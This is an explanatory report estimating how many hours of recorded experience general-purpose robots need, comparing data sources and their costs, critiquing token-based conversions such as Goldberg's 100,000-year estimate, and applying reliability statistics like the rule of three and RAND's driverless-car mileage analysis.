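# How Much Data General-Purpose Robots Need, and What That Implies for When They Will Arrive

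## What robots learn from and why rare situations matter

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical jobs, from cooking to packing boxes, without engineers reprogramming it for each one. Most developers now try to build such robots by training neural networks on recorded experience. This report is about how many hours of experience a robot would need before it could do most physical jobs in places it has never seen. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but no comparable public stock of robot experience exists, as Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, holds about 3,500 hours of recordings, which is less than two years of one person's full-time work.

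The value of an hour of recorded experience depends on what the recording contains and how a robot learns from it.

### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

Suppose a company wants a two-armed robot to fold shirts. An operator moves a pair of lightweight replica arms, and the robot's arms copy every movement. Steering a robot remotely like this is called teleoperation. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and the movement the operator commanded. Each complete fold is one demonstration, and the company collects a great many of them, with different shirts in different starting positions.

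Engineers use the demonstrations to train a policy, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Roboticists call this method behavioural cloning. In Potter's description, the training software takes one moment from a recording and feeds the policy the images and joint angles from that moment. The policy predicts the next movement, typically as a set of joint angles. The software compares this prediction with the movement the operator actually made and adjusts the policy's internal numbers slightly to shrink the difference. If *o* stands for the sensor readings at some moment, *a* for the operator's next movement and π for the policy, the simplest version of training reduces the average of (π(*o*) − *a*)² over all the moments in the demonstrations. A one-minute fold that the computer logs thirty times a second supplies 1,800 such moments, although neighbouring ones are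 almost identical.

After training, the robot works without the operator. Its policy repeatedly takes in data from the robot's cameras and joint sensors and outputs the next movement, until the shirt is folded. If a sleeve slips, the cloth is left in a shape that skilled operators rarely produced, so the policy has no close example to imitate. Its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors can pile up. One remedy is for a person to watch the robot, take over when a fold goes wrong and add the correction to the training data. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, cites clothes-folding experiments in which further expert demonstrations helped less and less while such corrections kept improving the results.

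### Where the recordings come from

Ye and colleagues arrange the sources of robot data in a pyramid. Data near the top matches the robot closely but is expensive to collect, while data near the base is plentiful but contains less information that a robot can act on directly.

A robot that already has a job collects the most closely matched data, because it records its own sensor readings, movements and their consequences in the places where it has to work. The record includes mistakes, which sometimes make up most of it. In ArmnetBench, a dataset mentioned in the survey, 2,288 of 3,118 unaided attempts at twelve tabletop tasks failed. But a failed attempt shows what went wrong without showing the right movement, and a robot reaches only the situations that its present skill allows. Customers may cover part of the cost. In Beijing, the household-services platform 58.com sends out a wheeled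 robot from the company X Square alongside a human cleaner for 149 yuan ($22) per three hours, and AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes such services as largely a data-gathering exercise. Developers hope for a data flywheel, in which working robots collect data that improves them, and the improvement puts more robots to work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this has a "chicken-and-egg problem", since robots must be somewhat useful before their work can yield good data.

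Teleoperation records nearly the same things, but the skill comes from a person controlling the robot. The movements suit the robot because the robot made them. But operators often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate handling awkward. Hardware and safety limits also keep collection inside laboratories, as Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*. The recordings therefore show few of the homes and workshops where robots would have to work.

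Teleoperated data is expensive. Yi (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an investigation for the Chinese business site Huxiu, found it selling for about 500 to 1,000 yuan ($75 to $150) an hour. Even that may not cover the cost of producing it. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a 2026 analysis in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, notes that each robot needs its own operator. At a data factory run by the robot maker AgiBot, one busy station produced about 200 clips of roughly eleven seconds in a day, or 36 minutes of data. The average across the building was less than seven minutes per robot per day, a gap that the newsletter attributes to idle stations, breakdowns and scene changes. With operators' wages and a 308,100-yuan humanoid that lasts three years, an hour of usable data costs roughly 740 to 890 yuan at the busy station's pace and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan at the average pace. The higher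 range is based on press reports of the factory's total output and would fall if AgiBot holds more data than it has disclosed.

Teleoperation hardware is getting cheaper, but the operator time it requires is not falling in the same way. *AoE* (2026), which proposes filming people as a less expensive alternative, puts the equipment for one teleoperator above $50,000. Plappert (2026), in *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, describes a complete one-arm rig for under €5,000, before tax and computing.

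People can also collect data without a robot by using a hand-held gripper with a camera on it to pick up cups or wipe counters wherever they happen to be. The device records the camera's view, the gripper's path through space and when it opens and closes. A policy trained on this data outputs gripper positions, and separate software works out the joint angles that would bring a particular arm there. The recordings contain no joint readings or information about motor behaviour, and nothing checks that the robot could reach the same spot. Position tracking can fail when the hand moves fast or something blocks the camera. *EgoLive* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human video, adds that the approach is hard to extend to robot hands with many fingers. *AoE* puts the equipment cost at $300 to $800 per person, and Yi says data gathered with portable equipment and no robot sells for 100 to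 300 yuan ($15 to $45) an hour.

First-person video needs only a camera on someone's head or chest, and it captures hands working with their natural speed and dexterity in real kitchens and factories. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that most such video contains no commands a robot could execute, and that a person's body, senses and viewpoint differ from a robot's. Hands often hide the contact that matters, and a camera cannot record how hard a seamstress presses on the cloth, an example from Yi. Developers deal with these problems by estimating hand positions from the images and translating them into robot movements, or by training a model to predict how the scene will change. They then add a smaller amount of robot data.

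Filming costs little. A garment factory in Yi's account pays its workers an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour to wear a camera. Rest of World, a technology news site, found a woman who films her chores for 20 yuan ($3) an hour, and *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) gives a rate of 250 rupees, just over $2. Turning the footage into training data costs much more. According to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, an unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk that an hour costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 to prepare. That would put a finished hour in the price range of teleoperation and well above the 100 to 300 yuan that Yi found. The two prices are probably for different products, since footage with exact hand positions and specified lighting takes more work to produce than plain footage.

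Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World in June 2026 that the case for using teleoperation and first-person video to prepare robots for arbitrary environments was "very unproven". But the chipmaker Nvidia has since reported clear gains from adding first-person video to the training of its robot model GR00T 2.

Internet video is more plentiful but harder to use. It costs almost nothing to collect, and it shows what objects look like, what people do with them and what tends to happen next. *RDT2* (2026), a paper on training with handheld grippers, describes it as unstructured, noisy and without the action labels a policy needs to train on it directly. Developers therefore use it to give models general knowledge. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the designers of GR00T N1, an earlier Nvidia model, put web data and human video at the base of their own data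 pyramid and relied on real-robot data to tie that knowledge to actual movement.

Synthetic data comes from a computer instead of the world. In a physics simulator, a program that computes how objects move and collide, a virtual robot can practise thousands of times in parallel. The simulator records exact commands, positions and contacts, which makes its data closer to the robot than internet video, and Ye and colleagues rank it that way. Once engineers have built the virtual scene, another hour of data costs very little. But the physics is approximate, especially for friction, cloth and liquids, so a policy may do worse on a real machine, a drop that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Simulation has long worked for walking, and researchers now use it for finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables, as Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* for Nvidia's blog. World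 models, which learn to predict what happens next, often as video, are a newer source of synthetic data. They can generate scenes that nobody has programmed, but some of those scenes may break the laws of physics.

### The long tail

On most evenings, a robot that clears the table after dinner encounters plates, glasses and cutlery. Occasionally it encounters a cracked glass, a pan that is still hot, a hearing aid inside a folded napkin, or a toddler who reaches for the knife at the same moment as the robot. If, for illustration, there were a thousand such oddities and each turned up on one evening in ten thousand, a household would wait 27 years on average for any particular one, but would see some oddity about every ten evenings. Situations like these, which are individually rare but together make up a large share of what a machine encounters, are called the long tail.

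Rare situations make data collection frustrating. A company that recorded a thousand dinners in this imaginary world would capture about a hundred oddities and still have no example of roughly nine hundred of the thousand kinds. More hours help only to the extent that they bring something new. Zhongyu Li, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Yi that repeating the same video until it adds up to 100,000 hours would provide hardly any useful information. Variety can come from ordinary changes of setting. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) quotes the head of Memories.ai, which sells first-person footage, on the value of filming two people making coffee in different kitchens.

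A policy does not need an example of every unusual situation. Practice with fragile things in general may be enough to prepare a robot for the cracked glass, but ordinary table-clearing does not prepare it for the toddler. Much of the disagreement about data is about how far training on some situations carries over to others.

The tail also helps explain why a robot that succeeds 95% of the time may be useless. If clearing the table takes twenty pick-ups, and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake on only about 36% of evenings (0.95^20) and mishandles one object an evening on average. Nobody knows in advance which object it will be, so someone has to watch, and that person could have cleared the table instead. The consequences of a failure matter as much as how often it happens, so the same success rate might be good enough in a warehouse where a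 parcel the robot fails to grasp comes round again on the belt.

Test scores can also overstate a robot's ability. A 95% score on ordinary tables covers few or none of the rare cases. Ye and colleagues add that a test recording only success can miss whether the robot let the object slip or squeezed it too hard along the way.

### Three different amounts of data

People who argue about how much data robots need often have different amounts in mind.

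A broadly competent robot can make a sensible attempt at a task it has never done, in a room it has never seen. Developers pursue this competence through pretraining, the initial training on a large and varied dataset. They usually combine several sources and measure the dataset in hours. Yi (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that Nvidia used about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation for GR00T 2.

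Adapting a competent model to one task takes far less data. Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on fifty tasks that were new to the robot, and it succeeded on 40% of attempts with no examples. After five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of recording, it succeeded on 95%. The same recordings would have taught an untrained network almost nothing. A robot said to have learned a job from five examples was first trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of data.

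Demonstrations cannot prove that a robot is reliable, because they record what a person did. That evidence has to come from the finished policy attempting the task without help, in conditions like those it will meet in use. A few dozen attempts can distinguish a robot that fails half the time from one that fails one time in twenty, but not one that fails one time in a hundred from one that fails one time in ten thousand. The rarer the failure, the more attempts it takes to measure. Real trials are also slow. West, writing for a company that sells data tools to robot developers, says in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that even a small evaluation takes hours or days. A developer can therefore be right that a robot learned a task from three minutes of data, while a sceptic is right that proving its reliability would take many thousands of attempts.

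Each time engineers retrain the policy, attempts from before the update become weaker evidence about the robot customers will get. Robots at work can supply training data and evidence of reliability in the same hours, but training on the data limits its use as evidence. After engineers train the policy on a particular failure, its later success in that situation no longer shows how it would handle a similar one that was never in the training data.

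## Estimates converted from language-model training data

The most quoted estimates of how much data robots need are based on how much text language models had been trained on when they became broadly useful. They assume that a robot needs a comparable amount of data and that there is a fair way to convert text into hours of experience. Both assumptions are doubtful, and small changes in them move the answer from about fifteen years of recording to more than a million years.

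### Goldberg's 100,000 years

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train current vision-language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, published it as an editorial in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data was then about one year long. Goldberg wrote that, at the collection rates of the time, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be available in 100,000 years.

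The editorial doesn't show the calculation behind its result, but it is easy to reconstruct. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and each averages about three quarters of an English word, so a training set of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 750 million hours, or roughly 86,000 years. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg said he uses 238 words a minute, which raises the total to about 90,000 years.

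Goldberg credits the idea to Kevin Black, a researcher at the robot company Physical Intelligence, who posted on X in November 2024. Goldberg explained the method in *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025), a podcast from the automation trade group A3. Black measured robot data in hours of teleoperation, with some 3,000 in a dataset pooled by Google and several universities and 10,000 at Physical Intelligence. He measured text in hours of reading, at perhaps two hours a book. The same method gives 1.2 billion hours for the text used to train Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Goldberg rounds 10,000 hours to "one year", which turns 1.2 billion hours into 120,000 years. The more exact figure is 137,000, since a year has 8,766 hours. In the abstract of an MIT talk, Goldberg states the gap as a ratio, 100,000x, which is clearer because it doesn't predict how long anyone will have to wait.

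The result depends heavily on the text chosen. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. Meta used 2 trillion for Llama 2 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

| Text | Tokens | Reading time at 250 words a minute |
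|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training set | 0.3 trillion | 1,700 years |
| Llama 2's training set | 2 trillion | 11,400 years |
| The set in the calculation above | 15 trillion | 86,000 years |
| All usable public text | 300 trillion | 1.7 million years |

Goldberg has described two different quantities. The editorial refers to data used in training, but he told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that he had looked at how much text exists on the internet, which is about twenty times the amount used in training. Training sets also keep growing. Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, although these include images, audio and video, to which reading speed doesn't sensibly apply.

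Goldberg told the Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point" about the wait, and he expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. He also thinks the estimated amount of data may be too low, because turning a stream of images into the motion of many joints is harder than predicting the next word. On the other hand, many robot policies start from a vision-language model that has already learned from the web what a mug is and what people do with it. The reading-time estimate doesn't account for this knowledge, which the policies don't have to learn again from robot data.

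### Paxton's robot-years

In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton uses a different conversion to estimate how long a robot would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2. He assumes the robot collects one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second. Recording without pause, it would need about 6,340 years (2 trillion tokens ÷ 10 per second ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year). Paxton gives 6,377, probably a one-digit typo. He then assumes that only a tenth of the robot's time yields useful data, which raises the estimate to about 63,400 years, and he rounds this up to 70,000.

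Paxton's estimate is close to Goldberg's only by coincidence. Goldberg counts hours of recording, while Paxton counts years of a robot's existence, nine tenths of which are wasted. In recording time, Paxton's estimate is only 6,340 years, or 56 million hours. That is about a fourteenth of the 86,000 years above, mostly because his training set is seven and a half times smaller.

His tenfold allowance for wasted time may be too small. It implies 2.4 useful hours per robot per day, but the busy station at AgiBot's data factory produced 36 minutes a day, and the average robot there produced less than seven. Collecting 2 trillion tokens would take about 250,000 robot-years at the busy station's pace and more than 1.3 million at the average robot's pace.

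Paxton is still fairly optimistic because he thinks the 70,000 years can be cut to 0.7. He divides them among 1,000 robots, then by ten because he assumes ten years of simulated data for every robot-year, and by ten again for human video. He thinks a billion dollars might pay for it. The two factors of ten shorten the estimate a hundredfold, and they come from the proportions that research groups used when they mixed data for particular tasks. In one of those experiments, researchers combined ten real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones. Such a result shows that a mixture worked, but not that a simulated hour can replace a real one at any scale. Paxton says the savings might not multiply, for instance if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object. One of his readers added that if a policy trained on one robot's body does not carry over to others, each type of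 robot might need its own 2 trillion tokens.

### What a second of recording is worth

Both estimates depend on how many text tokens they treat as equal to one second of robot data. Goldberg's method in effect uses about 5.6, the number of tokens a person reads per second at 250 words a minute. Paxton uses ten. *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data*, a post on the AI site Hugging Face, instead counts the tokens that software produces from raw video. One camera yields a million of them in 32.8 seconds, or about 30,500 a second.

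| Value of one second of recording | Recording needed to match 15 trillion text tokens |
|---|---|
| 5.6 tokens (reading speed) | 86,000 years |
| 10 tokens (one per frame) | 47,500 years |
| 30,500 tokens (raw video) | 15.6 years |

The robot and its task are the same in every row. The Hugging Face post warns that text tokens and video tokens are not equivalent, and the bottom row is certainly too generous. Paxton chose one token per frame because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and training works best on independent examples. According to Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* (2026), thirty frames of a gripper contain less information than thirty text tokens.

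Text is unusually dense in information because people observe the world, decide what matters and write that down. *Scaling Blind*, a newsletter essay, calls language "compressed cognition" for this reason. This suggests that robots would need more recorded data than a simple token count implies. But a robot does not need most of the information in text. For skills it does need, such as knowing how hard to squeeze a paper cup, a few seconds of practice may teach it more than a large amount of text would.

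Reading speed depends on human eyes and attention, so it has no bearing on either consideration. There is no reason why a robot should learn as much from a second of moving its arm as a language model learns from the words a person reads in a second. Goldberg's method gives a sense of how large language datasets are, but it contains no information about robots.

Other ways of measuring the gap give very different results. Wing quotes Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that robot datasets are 10 to 100 times smaller than those used for multimodal models. The blog post *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) puts the gap in coverage at a factor of 100,000 to a million.

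### The four-year-old

Children learn to handle the physical world from far less experience than any of these totals. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 1.8 years. That is about 1/55,000 of 100,000 years.

Robot developers have already passed this mark. Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 23,500 hours of teleoperation, more than a four-year-old's waking life, and on first-person video equal to 25 such lives. Yet GR00T 2 failed at 60% of its attempts at new tasks until someone gave it examples. Since the child has fewer hours of data, its advantage may come from a better way of learning, or from richer hours, because it can feel what it touches and chooses what to try next. LeCun uses the comparison to argue that a child has taken in at least as much data as a large language model, counted in bytes arriving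 through the eyes. Counted in hours, the child has far less data than the language model, so the result again depends on the unit.

A common reply is that evolution did much of the child's training in advance, and it probably did give children an advantage, but one that looks more like a better ability to learn than a hidden stock of experience. *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, gives evolution as the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Some ability is clearly inherited, since a foal can walk within hours of birth. But the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain, whereas a policy with 3 billion parameters takes up several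 gigabytes. Genes can pass on a well-designed hand, some reflexes, a rough wiring plan and good rules for learning. If children's advantage is mainly a better ability to learn, engineers could close part of the gap with better learning methods instead of more data.

People also learn physical skills that evolution could not have prepared them for. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm within hours. That person has had a lifetime of practice with other things, but eighteen years of waking life are only about 105,000 hours, or twelve continuous years, roughly 8,000 times less than 100,000 years.

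The same argument would have failed for language models. By the podcast's estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times larger, so a prediction of language models' data needs based on human learning would have been too low by that factor. If robots learn from experience as inefficiently as language models learn from text, the robot equivalent of a four-year-old's 16,000 hours is 1.2 billion hours, or 137,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's estimate. The agreement is mostly luck, because the ratio comes from language exposure by adulthood, while the hours come from a preschooler's physical experience. Still, children prove only that learning from so little data is possible, and current robots can't do it.

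### Targets nobody can check

Robot companies now talk about targets of 100,000 hours of data, a million hours or even 100 million. In August 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu published *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a discussion of these targets among four people who work on robots and robot data. Peng Pai, a co-founder of Coowa, which makes street-cleaning robots, said that many of the numbers come from past experience or from converting language-model tokens. Nobody can verify or refute them, because the industry has not yet reached the scale they describe.

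Peng prefers to ask what each new hour of data adds. Driving 100 kilometres along an empty road at midday may teach a robot almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush can reveal that its cameras and laser scanner give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Peng considers a company to have enough data for a given job when more would cost more to collect and process than it would bring in. That is a sensible rule for a business, but it can't be used to predict how many hours of data the job will need.

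Zheng Yujing, technology chief of a robot-data company, estimated that handling objects with the current kind of model requires at least 100,000 to a million hours of data. That is 11 to 114 years, and Goldberg's total is roughly 900 to 9,000 times larger. Guo Junliang, who runs pretraining at the robot company Spirit AI, gave a reason to expect a higher requirement. A chatbot can score well with an answer that only sounds reasonable, but a robot may fail completely if its hand is a few millimetres off.

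Peng's verdict fits the estimate of 100,000 years better than the estimate of a million hours. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the robot company Dyna has already trained models on up to a million hours of human video, so a claim that a million such hours are enough is becoming testable. If the models fall short, a defender of the claim could still say the videos were the wrong kind of data. As *Scaling Blind* points out, the field has no accepted measure of whether a dataset will make a better robot. A data target can be refuted only if it specifies in advance which kind of data it covers and what the robot should then be able to do.

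### How fast the hours could accumulate

Goldberg's waiting time of 100,000 years also assumes that collection never speeds up, an assumption that was soon out of date. Physical Intelligence gathered its 10,000 hours in six months, according to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), and repeating that pace would roughly halve the wait. Goldberg also mentions that Ambi's machines had stored 22 years of data in four years, although all of it came from sorting packages. The growth rate matters far more than the starting rate. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled that every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year.

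Most of the growth so far has been in human video. Nvidia's 23,500 hours of teleoperation are little more than twice what Physical Intelligence had, and the Chinese retailer JD combined about 8,000 hours of robot data with 53,000 hours of video of people.

The largest reported flow of data is also human video. It comes from an app that the humanoid maker Figure announced in August 2026, which pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* puts the intake at 30 minutes of video every second, which is 43,200 hours, or 4.9 years, of video a day. This is plausible if each of the app's 44,000 weekly users uploads about an hour a day. At this rate Figure would collect 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. The company says it is "on a path to 100x" and has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over twelve months. At a hundred times the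 current intake, collecting 100,000 years of video would take less than seven months.

These are raw uploads, from which Figure still has to remove poor footage, fraud and near-duplicates. It does not say how much remains. Lian He of Lightwheel, a supplier of robot data, told Huxiu that only a third to a half of a skilled collector's working day yields usable video. If the same share applied to Index, 56 years would become 110 to 170 years, and seven months would become 13 to 20 months. The usable share may well be lower for footage from the general public.

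More importantly, none of it is robot data in Goldberg's sense, because it records no motor commands. He estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but he does not count it towards closing the gap because nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary footage. Counting human video would make the 2025 gap closer to threefold than 100,000-fold. Video of hands at work is more useful to a robot than most of YouTube, but experiments are needed to show how much more.

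Teleoperation does record the commands, but labour is a bigger obstacle than price. At the 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour that Yi found, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $65 billion to $130 billion. At AgiBot's average pace and costs, they would cost over $500 billion. Large technology companies do spend on that scale, but 100,000 operators, each matching AgiBot's busy station for 300 days a year, would need 49 years to make the recordings.

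## The statistics of rare failures

Converting text into hours of experience leaves out how often a robot fails, which matters most to anyone buying one. Statisticians can start with a target failure rate and calculate how many attempts it takes to show that a robot meets it. If they also assume something about how rare situations are distributed, they can estimate how much experience the robot needs to reach that rate. Most of this work concerns driverless cars, whose failures can kill people.

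### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails at a fraction *p* of its attempts, and one attempt has no influence on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* attempts without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a flawless run, the highest failure rate that is still credible is, by convention, the one that would give such a run a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a robot completes *n* attempts without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. A robot with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* attempts without a failure. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A robot with a higher failure rate would have produced such a run less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below the bound. If the robot fails once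 during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3.

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist published videos of long unbroken runs by GEN-1, a model it had pretrained on half a million hours of recorded human activity. Applying the rule to the runs with a stated count gives these bounds:

| Task | Attempts in a row | Highest credible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
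| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |

The bounds hold only if somebody decided beforehand which attempts to count. A company that picks its best run afterwards can get a long streak from a mediocre robot. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folds boxes with a 99% success rate. A robot that fails 1% of the time has only a 13% chance of folding any particular 200 boxes without a mistake, but if it keeps folding, it will reach a streak of 200 after about 650 boxes on average. That takes a little over two hours at GEN-1's pace of 12.1 seconds a box. A robot that fails 2% of the time, which is worse than the bound in the table, would need about 2,800 boxes, or a little over nine hours. A genuine video of 200 straight successes can therefore come from a robot that fails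 more often than the bound allows.

Selection can't explain the block-packing result. A robot with a 1% failure rate would pack 1,800 blocks in a row about once in 70 million tries, so GEN-1 must be much better than 99% at that task. But Generalist counts blocks packed "without intervention", which is a looser standard than packing each one at the first try, because a robot can drop a block and pick it up again without help.

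Fixed conditions are a bigger problem than selection. The formula treats each attempt as an independent sample of the situations the robot will face, but folding 200 boxes of one design on one table under one set of lights does not amount to 200 separate tests. If most failures come from a new box design or a badly lit room, the whole run is closer to a single observation, for which the rule's exact form gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried fall short of 99% success, and that some would need higher rates to be useful.

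A customer who wanted evidence that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts would need 30,000 attempts without a failure, spread over the conditions in which the robot will work. At GEN-1's speed, folding 30,000 boxes would take about 100 hours, which a company could manage in a week or two. Testing would take much longer if the required failure rate were lower or each attempt took more time.

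### How many miles prove that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report came out, though driverless fleets have since driven much further.

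That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74% of the time.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Kalra and Paddock use

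*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. The result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. They also give a figure of 5 billion miles, but at that distance the test would miss a real improvement half the time. If the fleet were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
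|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The arithmetic behind these figures is right, but the assumptions mostly make them too low. The formula above calculates the spread from the safer rate throughout. It is more usual to use the human rate for the false-alarm part, which raises the requirement from 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also count deaths as independent events, but one crash can kill several people.

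The assumption that matters most for robots is that the machine stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the inference requires an unchanged system used in an unchanged way. Regular retraining violates that condition. Strigini still thinks the RAND conclusion is correct, since anyone who relies on accident-free mileage alone will wait a long time for an acceptable level of safety.

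The table also shows that common failures take little testing to measure. Most of a warehouse robot's mistakes are of this kind and do little harm. Home robots are a harder case. As a hypothetical standard, a regulator might want evidence of no more than one serious injury per million working hours. A maker would then need 3 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total, and they would have to work unaided and run the same version of the policy throughout.

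### How fast experience removes rare failures

Koopman (2018), a specialist in driverless car safety, uses an example to show why it can be so hard to make a machine reliable. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and a company drives it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds. The company will record about 1,000 surprises. If they come from 100 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles, the company has seen every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If they come from 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles, the company has seen only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never produce an acceptably safe car.

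Real situations presumably lie between the two cases, with some oddities fairly common and others extremely rare. A simple model covers the whole range by ranking the kinds of event from most to least common and letting kind *k* occur at a rate of *C*/*k*^*s* per hour. A large *s* means that rare kinds quickly become negligible, while an *s* close to 1 means a very long tail. If we assume that the robot fails the first time it meets each kind and never again, we can derive the remaining failure rate in a few steps.

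1. In *T* hours, the robot meets kind *k* about *CT*/*k*^*s* times on average.
2. It has probably met the kinds for which this number is above one and probably not met the others. The boundary is at kind *K*, where *CT*/*K*^*s* = 1, so *K* = (*CT*)^(1/*s*).
3. The remaining failure rate is the combined rate of everything beyond *K*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives *C* × *K*^(1−*s*) / (*s* − 1).
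4. Substituting for *K* shows that the failure rate falls in proportion to *T*^−(1−1/*s*).

A more careful calculation, which weights each kind by its chance of not having turned up yet, changes the constant but not the exponent. To cut the failure rate tenfold, *T* has to grow by a factor of 10^(*s*/(*s*−1)).

| *s* | Failure rate falls as | Data for a tenfold cut | Hours to reach 0.1%, if 10,000 hours gave 1% |
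|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *T*^(−2/3) | 32 times as much | 320,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(−1/2) | 100 times | 1 million |
| 1.5 | *T*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 10 million |

The value of *s* for a kitchen or a warehouse is unknown, and the amount of data needed depends greatly on it. Robot companies' targets of 100,000, a million and 100 million hours could all be consistent with this model. The largest target would correspond to an *s* of about 1.33 in the example above.

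*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same law for a program that memorises examples and fails on anything new, and simulations matched the predicted exponents. Hutter also tested the law on the words in a book, whose frequencies correspond to an *s* of about 1. It fitted the early part of the curve, but later the errors fell faster than predicted, because a book contains a limited number of different words. If the list of things that can go wrong in a kitchen is finite, a robot's failure rate would also eventually fall faster than the law predicts, though perhaps only after far more hours of data than anyone will collect.

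*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links exponential improvement to uniform settings and power-law improvement to settings with a heavy tail of rare situations. There is some evidence for this link in language models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits a model's behaviour into separate skills and reports tentatively that how often text requires each skill roughly follows a power law, with about the exponent needed to explain how the models improve.

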